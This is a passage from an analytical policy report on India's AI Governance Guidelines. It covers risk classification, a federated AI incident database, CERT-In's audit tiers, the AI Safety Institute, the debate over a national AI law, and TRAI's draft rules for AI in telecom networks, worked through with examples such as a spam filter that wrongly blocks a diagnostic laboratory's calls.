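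The committee singles out children and women for protection. It warns that recommendation engines exploit children's developing brains by putting engagement ahead of well-being, with long-term effects on their mental development. It thinks India could lead in building child safety into technology, but gives no example of how. It also notes that deepfakes, including fake sexual images, harm women the most.

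These two harms require different kinds of evidence. A fake nude picture of a woman is a single incident that she can report. A child who sleeps an hour less every night because of a video app may never have an incident that anyone would think to record, so researchers would need to follow children over time to find this harm.

### A risk classification built on recorded harm

The committee wants a risk classification designed for India's social, economic and cultural conditions and based on evidence of actual harm, because regulators can't work out which systems to deal with first from a list of risk types alone. A classification borrowed from Europe might omit caste, and error rates for speech recognition in English would be little help in judging how often it fails in Konkani.

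The committee's chairman had made a similar case a month earlier in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025). Raju and Ravindran argue that India's many languages, uneven digital literacy and social inequalities make a one-size-fits-all approach ineffective, and that it could widen existing gaps. But they also argue that people can't report incidents clearly without a standard way to classify risks.

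The Guidelines' action plan doesn't resolve this circularity. It makes the risk classification a short-term task and the incident database a medium-term one, so the classification is due before most of the evidence it should rest on. The sensible solution is to publish a provisional classification and revise it as incident reports come in.

A more serious objection is that recorded harm comes too late to prevent rare, severe disasters. Suppose 30 regional power grids each use an AI controller, and each has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic failure in any year. The chance that regulators would see no catastrophic failures in the first ten years is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, but the chance of at least one over 30 years is about 59%.

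The committee also recommends foresight research, scenario planning and simulation exercises. Raju and Ravindran define an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which would include near misses, such as a controller almost cutting power to a hospital before an engineer stepped in. If there are fifty near misses for every disaster, regulators who collect reports of them will usually get some warning.

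The action plan puts scenario planning in the long term, after the incident database. For the rarest and worst harms, scenario planning should come first, because there are few or no past incidents to learn from. Regulators could also classify a system by how bad its worst plausible failure would be and whether anyone could reverse it. This requires judgement, but regulators could do it before anyone is hurt.

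### How the incident database would work

The committee proposes a national database of AI incidents that is federated, meaning that the records stay in smaller databases that a central system can search. It would work roughly like this:

1. A sectoral regulator or another authorised body sets up a local database for its field.
2. Every local database follows the same schema, a fixed set of fields such as the type of system, the harm and the likely cause.
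3. Organisations and individuals report incidents to the local database.
4. The national system queries the local ones and combines the answers.

Suppose a bank's voice assistant sends money to the wrong person because it misheard a name in Odia, and a hospital's assistant books the wrong clinic for the same reason. The banking regulator and the health authority would each see only one mistake. If both incidents were recorded using a shared schema, a national search for speech recognition errors in Odia would find them and might lead to a common supplier. Without that schema, one record might read "payment error" and the other "patient complaint", and the search would miss the connection.

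The Guidelines define an incident in two ways. The main text uses the OECD's definition, under which the development, use or malfunction of AI must lead to a specific harm. The glossary requires a malfunction, an unintended outcome or unpredictable behaviour that could "potentially" cause harm. The glossary's definition includes near misses, which the OECD's excludes. But it seems to exclude deepfakes, which the OECD's includes, because an image generator that makes a fake picture on request is working as intended. The database should accept both kinds of incident and label them separately.

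Organisations would report voluntarily and in confidence, without the threat of penalties. The reasoning is that a company that expects a fine will keep quiet, and others will repeat its mistake. But the committee doesn't explain whether a regulator that learned of the reported conduct in another way could still punish it. It should be able to, because otherwise a company that had ignored a known fault for a year could escape any penalty by reporting it the day before an inspection.

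Counts of voluntary reports are also hard to interpret. If banks file 40 reports and hospitals file 5, hospitals may have safer systems, fewer systems or less time for paperwork. The database would be better for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does, which limits its use for ranking risks.

Raju and Ravindran would go further than the committee that Ravindran chaired. They want an independent ombudsman to run the system, and mandatory reporting by developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems. They would also gather incidents automatically from news stories and legal documents, and keep a public register of the AI systems that government uses, including those that decide on welfare. A register would have been useful in Telangana, where families lost their rations because of a system they may never have heard of. The Guidelines adopt the federated design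 but not the ombudsman, the duty to report or the register.

Progress has been slow. A January 2026 white paper from the government's Principal Scientific Adviser still described the database as something to be created, according to *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). The official explainer of February 2026 still listed it as a medium-term task. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has drafted one piece, a reporting standard that starts with telecoms. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes the standard as focused on learning from incidents.

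### Anomaly detection and early warning

Anomaly detection compares a system's current behaviour with its normal behaviour. It is meant to catch failures as they begin, whereas incident reports describe them afterwards.

Suppose a bank's fraud model blocks an average of 100 payments a day, with a standard deviation of 10, so most days fall between 90 and 110. The bank sets an alarm at 130. One morning a software update introduces a fault, and the model has blocked 130 payments by noon. The alarm sounds, and staff restore the previous version before the model blocks thousands of customers' payments.

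If the daily numbers follow a bell curve, an alarm threshold of 130 will produce a false alarm about once every two years. A threshold of 120 would catch smaller faults, but it would produce about eight false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore the alarm.

Some failures would trigger neither alarm. If the number of blocked payments rose by one a day and the bank kept updating its baseline, no single day would stand out. The total could also stay at 100 while the model blocked more payments from migrant workers and fewer from everyone else. The bank would need to monitor groups separately to notice that, so resilience and fairness partly depend on the same data.

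Attackers have a reason to stay below the threshold, and early warning can fail to detect them. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026), the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency that responds to cyberattacks, reported in October 2026 that most companies targeted by AI models and agents did not know anyone had breached their networks.

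CERT-In also uses AI for defence. In July 2026, Minister Jitin Prasada told Parliament that it had deployed AI systems to detect malicious internet domains and that 1,470 people from 345 organisations had taken part in its exercises, according to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026). Exercises like these are the closest match to the simulations that MeitY's committee recommended, though they focus on cyberattacks.

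### CERT-In's audit guidelines of November 2026

CERT-In had already encouraged organisations to run continuous cybersecurity audits in a blueprint that JSA (2026), a law firm, summarised in June. On 4 November 2026 it issued much more detailed guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems. Every AI system, in any sector, should go into one of four tiers: low, moderate, high or critical risk. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) lists the factors that determine the tier:

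- how severe a security incident is
- how much the system decides on its own
- how sensitive, extensive and exposed the affected data is
- whether anyone could reverse the damage or recover the data

The depth, frequency and independence of audits vary with the tier, and presumably increase at higher tiers. Audits at every tier should cover nine domains, including security, data quality, privacy, bias and explainability. Organisations should also report AI security incidents to CERT-In within six hours, keep logs for 180 days and be able to trace changes to training data, prompts and settings.

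The tiers partly answer the objection about rare disasters. An AI controller for a power grid would rank as critical even if no such controller had ever failed, because it acts on its own and a blackout can do irreversible damage. CERT-In already has a working classification, while MeitY does not yet have the evidence-based one its committee recommended. But the two have different purposes. A tier based on the severity of a security incident might be too low for a loan model that nobody has hacked but that could discriminate against thousands of applicants.

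Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that CERT-In holds startups to the same requirements as large companies for high-risk and critical systems. This is right in principle, because a faulty controller at a water plant is just as dangerous if five people built it. But an audit that a large company can easily afford could use up much of a startup's budget. A shared testing service or a subsidy for audits would help without lowering the standard.

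Hindustan Times notes that the guidelines give no legal provision, starting date or consequences for organisations that don't follow them. Some of their demands have a firmer basis elsewhere. CERT-In's directions of April 2022, issued under section 70B of the IT Act, already require organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. But the six hours start when an organisation notices an incident or hears about it from someone else, so a company that never learns of a breach never has to report it. This makes regular audits the more important demand in the new guidelines, but their legal status is also the most uncertain.

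### The AI Safety Institute

Testing can find dangers before anyone records an incident, and the Guidelines assign it mainly to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government announced in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities, research bodies and private partners join a central hub and take on projects. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described the institute as a network of academia, startups, industry and government.

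MeitY's committee wants the institute to test AI systems, draft standards and testing methods, promote tools for reducing bias and explaining decisions, and represent India in the international network of such institutes. It also wants forecasting research on online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition. These subjects are worthwhile, but they do not include power grid failure.

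The hub-and-spoke model suits a country with so many languages, because a university in Odisha can test a chatbot in Odia better than an office in Delhi can. The RBI committee wanted one of the spokes to be a dedicated institution for finance. The weakness is the institute's limited access to companies' models. The Guidelines leave enforcement to sectoral regulators and don't propose letting the institute demand a model for testing. It can download models with openly available weights, but it would need a company's cooperation to examine the inner workings of any others.

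The institute could usefully test the seventh sutra's advice by running the same attacks on small and large models in several Indian languages, then publishing how many attacks succeeded and how much electricity each model used. A hospital choosing between two models could then see how much security it would give up for a lower electricity bill.

### Lightweight models and 100,000 GPUs

The committee doesn't define a "lightweight" model. Its glossary describes small language models as "smaller in scope and scale", without giving a size limit. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. A standard language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it writes. For a 500-token answer, a model with 3 billion parameters needs about 3 trillion operations, and one with 70 billion about 70 trillion.

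The electricity saved is usually less than this 23-fold difference suggests, because chips also use energy when moving data and when idle. If the small model has to write ten times as much to reach the same answer, its advantage in operations also shrinks to a little over twofold.

Training a new small model also takes energy. If the training used 500 megawatt-hours and the model then saved one watt-hour per question, it would have to answer 500 million questions to make up for the training. A model for one small bank might never answer that many. The RBI committee proposed a good solution, although it was thinking more about cost and control: AI models built for Indian finance as a public good, which many institutions could adapt instead of each training its own. It also suggested other kinds of model where a language model isn't the best tool. For example, a bank can add up the points on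 a credit scorecard without a language model.

Meanwhile, the government is expanding the supply of GPUs, the chips that do most of this computing. The IndiaAI Mission announced more than 18,000 in January 2025 and had over 38,000 by the end of August. It offers them to startups, researchers and developers at subsidised rates. The official explainer gives a target of 100,000.

For a rough idea of the electricity involved, suppose every chip drew 700 watts, the maximum rating of Nvidia's widely used H100:

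| | 38,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Power at full load | 27 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
| Electricity in a year at full load | 233 gigawatt-hours | 613 gigawatt-hours |

The larger figure is about as much electricity as 440,000 people use in a year, at India's average of roughly 1,400 kilowatt-hours each. Actual consumption could be lower because some chips need less power and few run at full load all year, but cooling and other equipment would add to it.

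The expansion can be consistent with the advice to use small models, because developers need GPUs to train those too and, as the committee points out, safety testing takes computing power. But the subsidy weakens the incentive to economise. The government covers up to 25% of computing costs for the first four startups building Indian foundation models, so a startup that cut its computing bill by ₹100 could keep as little as ₹75 of the saving.

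Neither the recommendations in Part 2 of the Guidelines nor the practical guidance in Part 4 covers energy use. The transparency reports that firms should publish cover harm to individuals and society, but not electricity or water use. Since the government decides who gets the subsidised GPUs, it could ask applicants to report how much electricity their projects use and to show that they tried a smaller model before requesting chips for a larger one.

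## What legal force the principles have

The seven sutras have no legal force. For example, a startup that trains an enormous AI model when a small one would do ignores the seventh sutra but breaks no law. A regulator can't fine a company for breaching a sutra, and a court can't award damages for it, because the India AI Governance Guidelines are a committee's recommendations. Parliament did not vote on them, and MeitY did not issue them as rules under any Act.

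A sutra can still gain force indirectly, when a binding rule requires what the sutra recommends. MeitY (November 2025) mentions four ways this could happen. The last two examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Route | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laws | Police, regulators and courts | Police charge a man who used a deepfake to impersonate someone |
| Amendments | Parliament for an Act, or a ministry for the rules under it | MeitY's 2026 rules on labelling AI-generated content |
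| Sectoral rules | A regulator, within the powers its own statute gives it | The central bank requires lenders to have a person reconsider refusals |
| Voluntary measures made mandatory | A regulator or ministry | A voluntary fairness test becomes compulsory for hiring tools |

Whichever route the government takes, a court would apply the words of the statute or rule, not those of the sutra. The sutra might still have a small influence. A judge deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care with a diagnostic tool could look to the Guidelines for what careful deployers do, as judges sometimes do with industry codes. But the hospital's lawyers would point out that the principle calls for human control only "as far as possible", which makes a breach hard to prove.

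### The harms that existing laws cover

The drafting committee reviewed India's laws and concluded that they could deal with many of the risks of AI. It supported this conclusion by matching seven kinds of harm to statutes, in a list it calls illustrative. The last column of the table is this report's judgement about which sutra each law supports.

| Harm | Laws the committee lists | Closest sutra |
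|---|---|---|
| AI-generated sexual video of a child | IT Act; the criminal code; the 2012 Act on sexual offences against children | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Impersonation with a deepfake | The criminal code; IT Act | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Training a model on personal data without consent | DPDP Act; IT Act | None |
| Misleading advertisements for an AI service | Consumer Protection Act | Trust is the Foundation |
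| Copyrighted material in AI-generated content | Copyright Act | None |
| Manipulating the stock market with AI | SEBI Act; Banking Regulation Act; regulators' guidelines | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Discrimination by recruitment tools | Four statutes on disability, transgender people, wages and caste | Fairness and Equity |

These laws work best when someone uses AI to commit an offence they already cover. Section 66D of the IT Act, for example, punishes people who cheat by impersonating someone with a computer, whether the impostor edited a video by hand or generated it with AI.

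They give much less support to the principles about how a system should make decisions. The seven harms do not include a refusal that no human reviewed or that nobody could explain, so the list does not support People First or most of Understandable by Design. Innovation over Restraint hardly needs support, since it is mainly a request that regulators hold back.

Even when an existing law applies, it may not help yet. For example, the DPDP Act's consent requirements start only in May 2027. The committee also accepts that existing laws depend on "predictable and timely enforcement", but gives no figures on how often agencies enforce them.

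### Scans that reveal the sex of a foetus

The committee's clearest example of a gap is the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act. India passed this law in 1994 to stop parents from finding out the sex of a foetus and aborting girls. It mainly regulates clinics, which must register and keep records of their scans. The committee wants the government to review the law because people could misuse AI models that analyse medical images to find out a foetus's sex.

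Imagine that a registered clinic gives a pregnant woman a routine scan and does not tell her the sex of the foetus. Her husband uploads a photograph of the scan to an app, which guesses that the child is a girl. The clinic has obeyed the law, so an inspector who visits it will find nothing wrong. The app's maker may have broken the law, since the Act forbids anyone to reveal the sex of a foetus, but the maker may be in another country. If the husband ran an open model on his own laptop instead, there may be no company to prosecute.

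A court could interpret the old ban broadly enough to cover the app, but it could not easily require every developer of a medical imaging model to test whether the model can identify sex, or to block that answer. Those would be new duties, which are for Parliament or a regulator to create. Existing laws can often punish people who misuse AI, but they seldom specify what developers must check beforehand.

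### Incentives for voluntary measures

New duties take time, so the committee wants firms to adopt voluntary measures first. It suggests four incentives:

- access to regulatory sandboxes for firms that adopt voluntary safeguards
- certificates, ratings or endorsements from the government
- technical help, such as toolkits and playbooks
- venture capital for firms that innovate responsibly

It also suggests tax rebates for small businesses that buy certified AI products. The rebates could work better than a government endorsement because they would give customers a reason to ask for the certificate.

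The sandbox would reward a firm with relief from some binding rules in return for a promise to follow non-binding ones. This is a strange exchange, but it is reasonable if the voluntary safeguards protect people about as well as the rules the firm is excused from, and someone would have to check that they do.

The government has more influence over investment than the committee uses. It already helps pay the computing costs of four startups building Indian models, providing 40% of the support as grants and 60% as equity. It could make that money conditional on an independent audit. It has no such influence over private investors, who will prefer a responsible firm only if they expect it to earn more.

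Rewards also tend to attract the firms that least need to improve. Say a fairness certificate would bring any lender ₹10 lakh (₹1 million) in extra profit, and the audit costs ₹4 lakh. A lender with a good model applies. A lender whose model wrongly refuses many self-employed borrowers would have to spend another ₹30 lakh fixing the model to pass, so it doesn't apply, and only a compulsory test would reach it.

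It is hard to judge whether Indian firms keep their voluntary commitments. The committee wants researchers to study the impact of these measures, but it gives no figures on compliance. The official explainer of February 2026 lists as a current problem that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". The Reserve Bank of India committee found that few of the financial firms using AI kept audit logs, but that doesn't show how many had promised to keep them.

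Nasscom, the technology industry association, publishes a playbook for developers that MeitY's committee cites as an example of voluntary principles. In June 2026, Nasscom held a closed-door meeting with the UN human rights office, where participants discussed the gap between such principles and what happens in practice. Nasscom said afterwards that the next phase of governance must be "rooted in practical implementation", according to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). The statement suggests that the industry itself sees a problem, but it doesn't show how many developers follow the playbook.

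Regulators will need such a measure. The committee expects voluntary schemes to supply "the evidence base for binding rules", with some becoming mandatory "as the industry matures", but it sets no test for when the industry is mature enough. A regulator could set one in advance. For example, the RBI could announce that it would make fairness tests compulsory if fewer than 80% of lenders published them by the end of 2027. This would give lenders a reason to publish voluntarily, at no cost to the government.

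### The action plan after thirteen months

The committee's action plan has three stages without dates, so most of it can't officially be late. The main items stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Item | Planned for | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Short term | Created in April 2026 under another name |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Short term | Created in April 2026 |
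| Indian risk framework | Short term | Still to be done in February 2026; unclear since |
| Master circular on the laws that apply to AI | Short term | Still to be done in February 2026; unclear since |
| Schedule for compliance with accountability measures | November 2026 at the latest | Unclear |
| Amendments to existing laws | Medium term | IT Rules amended in February 2026; changes to the IT Act under discussion |
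| National incident database | Medium term | Telecom reporting standard in draft |
| New laws | Long term | Consultation paper in preparation |

The AI Governance Group now exists as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* describes its task as coordinating policy across ministries, departments and regulators, in almost the same words as the first function in the Guidelines. The word "Economic" reflects a wider job. Officials told Aryan they expected the group to concentrate funding on a few uses of AI in health, farming and education, with measurable results in 12 to 18 months, and to identify which jobs AI threatens.

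The group's membership also differs from the proposal. The drafting committee wanted the government's Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, and seats for regulators such as the RBI, the telecom regulator and the Data Protection Board. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, chairs the group instead, with his deputy Jitin Prasada as vice-chair. The other members named in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* include the scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, senior officials from three departments and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

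A minister can probably get other ministries to act more easily than an adviser can. But the group is now less independent of Vaishnaw's ministry, which also promotes AI. IAPP's list includes no regulators, though it may be incomplete. If regulators have no seats, the government has left out the bodies that the Guidelines rely on for enforcement.

The government announced the expert committee, under its proposed name, on 18 April 2026 and drew its members from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). The committee advises AIGEG and has no power over firms. The announcements describe the two bodies' creation, duties and membership, but not whether either has met.

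The master circular would be the easiest document in the plan to produce. It would list the regulations that apply to AI, along with best practices. A hospital buying a diagnostic model, for example, could look up its duties under data protection, consumer and medical law in one place. The circular would create no new duties, but it would make it harder for a firm to claim it didn't know about its existing ones.

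The Guidelines are less clear about the compliance schedule. They say that MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance, in a sentence that ends "in the next 9-12 months". This could mean that the ministry would publish the schedule in that time, or that firms would comply by then. Either way, the period ended on 5 November 2026, and the word "may" did not commit the ministry to publishing a schedule at all.

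The committee intended to first collect evidence from voluntary measures and incident reports, then amend existing laws where they fell short, and consider new laws last. But the government is now preparing to consult on a new law before the national incident database exists.

### How the government came round to an AI law

The committee wrote in November 2025 that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", but it qualified this with "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks". Its plan included new laws in the long term, so the main change is in the timing.

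S. Krishnan, the IT secretary, wrote the foreword to the Guidelines. Eight months later, on 3 July 2026, he said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", as The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported. He thought existing laws had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes but might no longer be enough. The ministry could prepare a draft, but he gave no date for a law. Vaishnaw had said in June that the IT Act predated the rapid rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework.

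Krishnan gave another reason later in July. He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now regulating access to some frontier models, the most capable ones. In the same interview, covered in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he called for "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation. In these remarks, the two officials pointed to changes in the technology and in other countries' policies, and neither argued that voluntary measures had failed.

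In April, officials described a single framework for all AI companies. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper that would focus on safety, deepfakes and skills. The minister said that legislation alone could not govern AI and called for "a techno-legal solution", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later, he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

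By 6 December the paper was about four weeks late. Hindustan Times linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption and to the advances in AI models that the ministry cited. Until the paper appears, nobody outside the government can tell which sutras a law would make binding.

A consultation paper could also take years to lead to an enforceable duty. The ministry would have to consider the comments and draft a bill, both houses of Parliament would have to pass it, and the ministry would probably then have to write rules. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, and most of its duties will start in May 2027, almost four years later. If Parliament passed an AI law in 2027 and it took as long to come into force, it would not fully apply until about 2031.

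### Whether India needs a statute

The best argument for a statute is that it could give people rights. Pattanaik cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found that most countries in the Global South have only "soft law", meaning frameworks that set a direction but can't create binding rights. The sutras recommend human oversight and clear explanations, but the widow in Telangana who lost her rice ration could not have gone to court to demand either. A statute could have entitled her to a reason, a review by an official, and her rice until the review was over.

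Pattanaik also objects to rules that Parliament never voted on, which a ministry can drop as easily as MeitY dropped its permission requirement in March 2024. An Act would be harder to reverse, but if it left the details to the ministry, the ministry could still change those details on its own.

A third argument is that a law could bind the state as well as companies, as Pattanaik wants, though this depends on what the drafters include. The DPDP Act, for example, lets the central government exempt its own agencies. In July Krishnan spoke of guardrails that "AI platforms must follow", and Vaishnaw's reported priorities in October did not include decisions by welfare departments, so India could easily pass an AI law that would not help the widow.

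AI changes faster than Parliament legislates, which is an argument against a statute. Krishnan called keeping pace with it "a fine line", and advances in AI have apparently overtaken even the consultation paper, which is late. The drafting committee preferred voluntary measures partly because they can change quickly and don't burden a young industry.

A law could also cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. If compliance cost every company ₹50 lakh a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a startup with sales of ₹5 crore (₹50 million), but only 0.05% for a company with sales of ₹1,000 crore. Large companies might welcome a law that kept small rivals out. Drafters could reduce this problem by attaching duties to risky uses, so that a startup selling a spelling checker had almost nothing to do. Startups building medical or lending tools would still bear the cost, but the government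 could subsidise their audits.

An AI law can be less strict than the European Union's, which puts heavy requirements on high-risk systems. The committee's survey of other countries includes South Korea, whose law is moderately enforced through administrative fines, and Japan, whose 2025 AI law relies on non-binding guidelines. Japan's example also shows that principles can remain non-binding even after a country passes an AI law.

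The objection about speed is much stronger against technical rules for advanced models than against people's rights, and it justifies taking more time only over the rules. A rule for models above a certain size could be out of date within a year, because developers keep making smaller models more capable. A family's right to know why the state stopped its rice ration does not depend on which model the state used, or on whether it used AI at all. Parliament could put rights like this in an Act that binds the state as well as companies, and leave the technical requirements to rules that the ministry must review every year.

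## How telecom and finance regulators turn the principles into duties

Sectoral regulators can make some of the sutras binding without waiting for an AI law, but the results differ between telecoms and finance, even when regulators start from the same principle.

### The telecom draft of October 2026

TRAI, the telecom regulator, published draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services on 30 October 2026. It aims for the "consistent and responsible implementation" of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in its sector, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). TRAI asked for comments by 27 November, but the deadline seems to have moved, since in early December it still listed the consultation as open and had attached an extension letter.

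In 2023, TRAI recommended a framework for every sector, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses of AI that directly affect people and an independent statutory body to oversee it, according to Legal 500's summary. Two years later, MeitY's committee chose a mostly voluntary approach. The October draft applies part of TRAI's 2023 proposal to telecom, the one industry where TRAI can act itself.

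The draft covers licensed operators, such as Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel, and companies authorised to build or run networks, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). An operator that uses AI, or plans to, would have to do the following:

1. **Adopt a policy.** The board approves an AI policy, and the operator reviews it at least once every financial year. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* lists its contents as risk assessment, deployment approvals, data governance, human oversight and complaints.
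2. **Set up a committee.** A senior executive leads an AI Governance and Safety Committee, which reviews how the systems perform and makes sure that someone corrects any problems.
3. **Classify each system.** The operator rates it as high, medium or low risk, based on its importance to the network, its financial and operational effects, and its possible effects on consumers.
4. **Test and approve it.** The operator assesses the system, and a designated officer approves it before anyone uses it.
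5. **Supervise it.** Employees monitor the system and step in when it makes a wrong decision.
6. **Record what goes wrong.** The operator investigates every AI incident and reports the critical and high-severity ones to TRAI.

*TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) gives examples of the risk classes. A system that manages network traffic could be high-risk, because one wrong decision could disrupt mobile service across an area, while a chatbot that answers routine questions might rank lower. But the approval and the tests apply to every system, so it is unclear how much an operator gains from a low-risk rating. TRAI's earlier approach was clearer on this point. Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections*, a summary of a February 2026 session, describes that approach as self-regulation for low-risk uses and stricter obligations for high-risk ones.

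Operators would also need an assessment whenever they modify a system, which is sensible because an update can break a system that passed its first test. Read literally, though, this rule would require 365 assessments a year for a spam filter that learns from new data every night. TRAI should specify how large a change must be to require a new assessment.

### Which sutras get a duty

IANS reports that the draft is meant to implement a framework based on the seven sutras, but the press accounts don't link specific duties to specific sutras. The matches in this table are inferences from the wording.

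| Proposed duty | Closest sutra |
|---|---|
| Board-approved policy, governance committee and designated officer | Accountability |
| Responsibility for AI bought from vendors | Accountability |
| Risk classification, and tests of whether a system works reliably | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Checks that a system produces fair results | Fairness and Equity |
| Monitoring and intervention by staff | People First |
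| Incident records and reports to TRAI | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| A complaints process, and a database of harm to telecom users | Accountability; Trust is the Foundation |
| Secure and lawful handling of data | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability for security; none for privacy |

Accountability gets the most duties, probably because they are the easiest to check. An inspector can ask for a signed policy or the name of the officer who approved a system. It is harder to establish whether a system's results are fair, and the reported fairness duty doesn't include a measure or a threshold.

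None of the reported duties is specific to Understandable by Design. An operator would have to document a great deal for its board, its committee and TRAI, but it wouldn't have to tell customers when AI makes a decision about them or explain the decision. The reported duties also don't cover the environmental part of the seventh sutra or the inclusion part of the fourth.

Innovation over Restraint is mainly advice to regulators, and TRAI seems to have followed some of it. The operator's own officer approves each system, so the operator wouldn't need a TRAI licence for each one. The weakness is that the company that wants to use a system also decides whether it may.

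### Whether the telecom duties would bind

Free Press Journal describes the proposals as not yet binding. It is less clear whether they will bind operators once TRAI finishes the text. TRAI can make regulations and issue directions that operators must obey, but it has called this document "guidelines", whereas its draft rules on spam have "Regulations" in the title. Even duties worded as "must" would bind operators only if TRAI issued the final text under one of its binding powers or the government added the duties to operators' licences.

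Even a binding version would have gaps. TRAI hasn't defined the four levels of incident severity, so an operator could rate an embarrassing failure as "moderate" and not report it. TRAI also hasn't set a deadline for reports, and the press accounts don't mention a penalty for a missing policy or a late report.

The costs are also uncertain, since the draft doesn't estimate what compliance would cost, according to EconoTimes, which adds that the draft sets no date for a final decision. In *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators*, the trade journalist Baburajan (2026) expects that operators could have to spend more on risk management, internal audits, cybersecurity and training, though this is the journalist's judgement and not a figure from the companies.

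The best indication of what mobile operators want comes from an earlier consultation on spam. Their association, COAI (2026), responded to TRAI's plan by proposing an alternative that would use the AI spam detection its members already run. This suggests that operators want AI to do more of this work, but the October draft would make them responsible for the AI's mistakes.

### A laboratory that looks like a spammer

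Suppose a diagnostic laboratory phones 300 patients every morning to tell them their results are ready. Like a telemarketer's calls, most of these last under 20 seconds and go to people who have never phoned the caller. A telecom operator's AI filter, bought from a vendor, classifies the laboratory as a spammer and blocks its number, so one patient doesn't hear about a result that needs urgent treatment.

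Before the block, the operator would have classified the filter by risk. The network can run without it, but it controls who can reach whom, so it should be rated at least medium-risk. The impact assessment should have identified honest callers who behave like spammers, such as laboratories, schools and blood banks, and the tests should have measured how often the filter blocks them. Overall accuracy would hide the problem. If the filter checks 1,000 numbers, including ten from such callers, and wrongly blocks five of those ten and nobody else, it is still 99.5% accurate.

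Employees would have to monitor the filter while it is running and intervene. They can't check each decision, because Indian operators report blocking about 400 million spam calls a day, according to Digital Watch. At 30 seconds a call, checking them all would take more than 400,000 people working eight hours a day. Yet if even 0.1% of the blocked calls were legitimate, the filters would be stopping 400,000 legitimate calls a day.

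Human oversight therefore has to mean choosing a sensible threshold, checking samples and unblocking numbers quickly. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, made a similar case six weeks before the draft came out. In The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026), he cautioned against wrongly identifying legitimate callers as harmful and said that automated risk classification needs suitable thresholds, safeguards and review. He also wanted operators to consider in advance whether they could quickly override a wrong decision. An operator could reduce the damage further by blocking only the numbers it is most confident about and showing a warning on the patient's screen for less certain cases.

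The laboratory first has to find out that a filter blocked its call. Its patients can't complain about a call they never received, and the reported duties don't require the operator to tell callers when a filter blocks them. Once the laboratory complains, the operator would have to investigate, record the incident in one database and record the harm and its resolution in another. Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) reports that operators would be directly answerable for AI they buy, so the operator couldn't send the laboratory to the vendor. None of the reported duties would entitle the laboratory or the patient to compensation.

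TRAI might never hear about it. One blocked laboratory would probably count as a low or moderate incident, which the operator doesn't have to report. If the same fault blocked 40 laboratories and the operator recorded each one separately, all 40 could stay below the reporting level. The severity criteria should count incidents with the same cause together. A common format for the records would help. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has released a technical standard for recording AI failures and harms, according to *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents* (Bansal, 2025).

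There is also a problem if the patient's operator wrongly blocked the call and the laboratory is not that operator's customer. The database is for harm to "telecom users", which could include the laboratory, but TRAI should state that a blocked caller can complain to whichever operator blocked the call.

The laboratory may have a firmer remedy in the ordinary regulations on telecom complaints, which bind operators and which TRAI amended on 2 November 2026. The draft had proposed fining operators ₹1,000 for each complaint they improperly dismissed and ₹5,000 for each appeal they wrongly decided. These fines might not worry a large operator over one laboratory, but they would add up if it routinely dismissed complaints about its filter.

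The same error could do much more harm under a separate proposal. In March 2026 TRAI published draft spam rules under which an AI alert could lead to disconnection even if no subscriber had complained, according to PTI's *TRAI proposes disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts*. The caller would lose all its connections, including those it had never misused. A mistake about the line the laboratory uses to call out could therefore cut off the line patients use to call in. A person should review the evidence before any disconnection. Disconnections are far rarer than blocked calls, so the argument that human review is impossible doesn't apply.

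### The RBI committee's 26 recommendations

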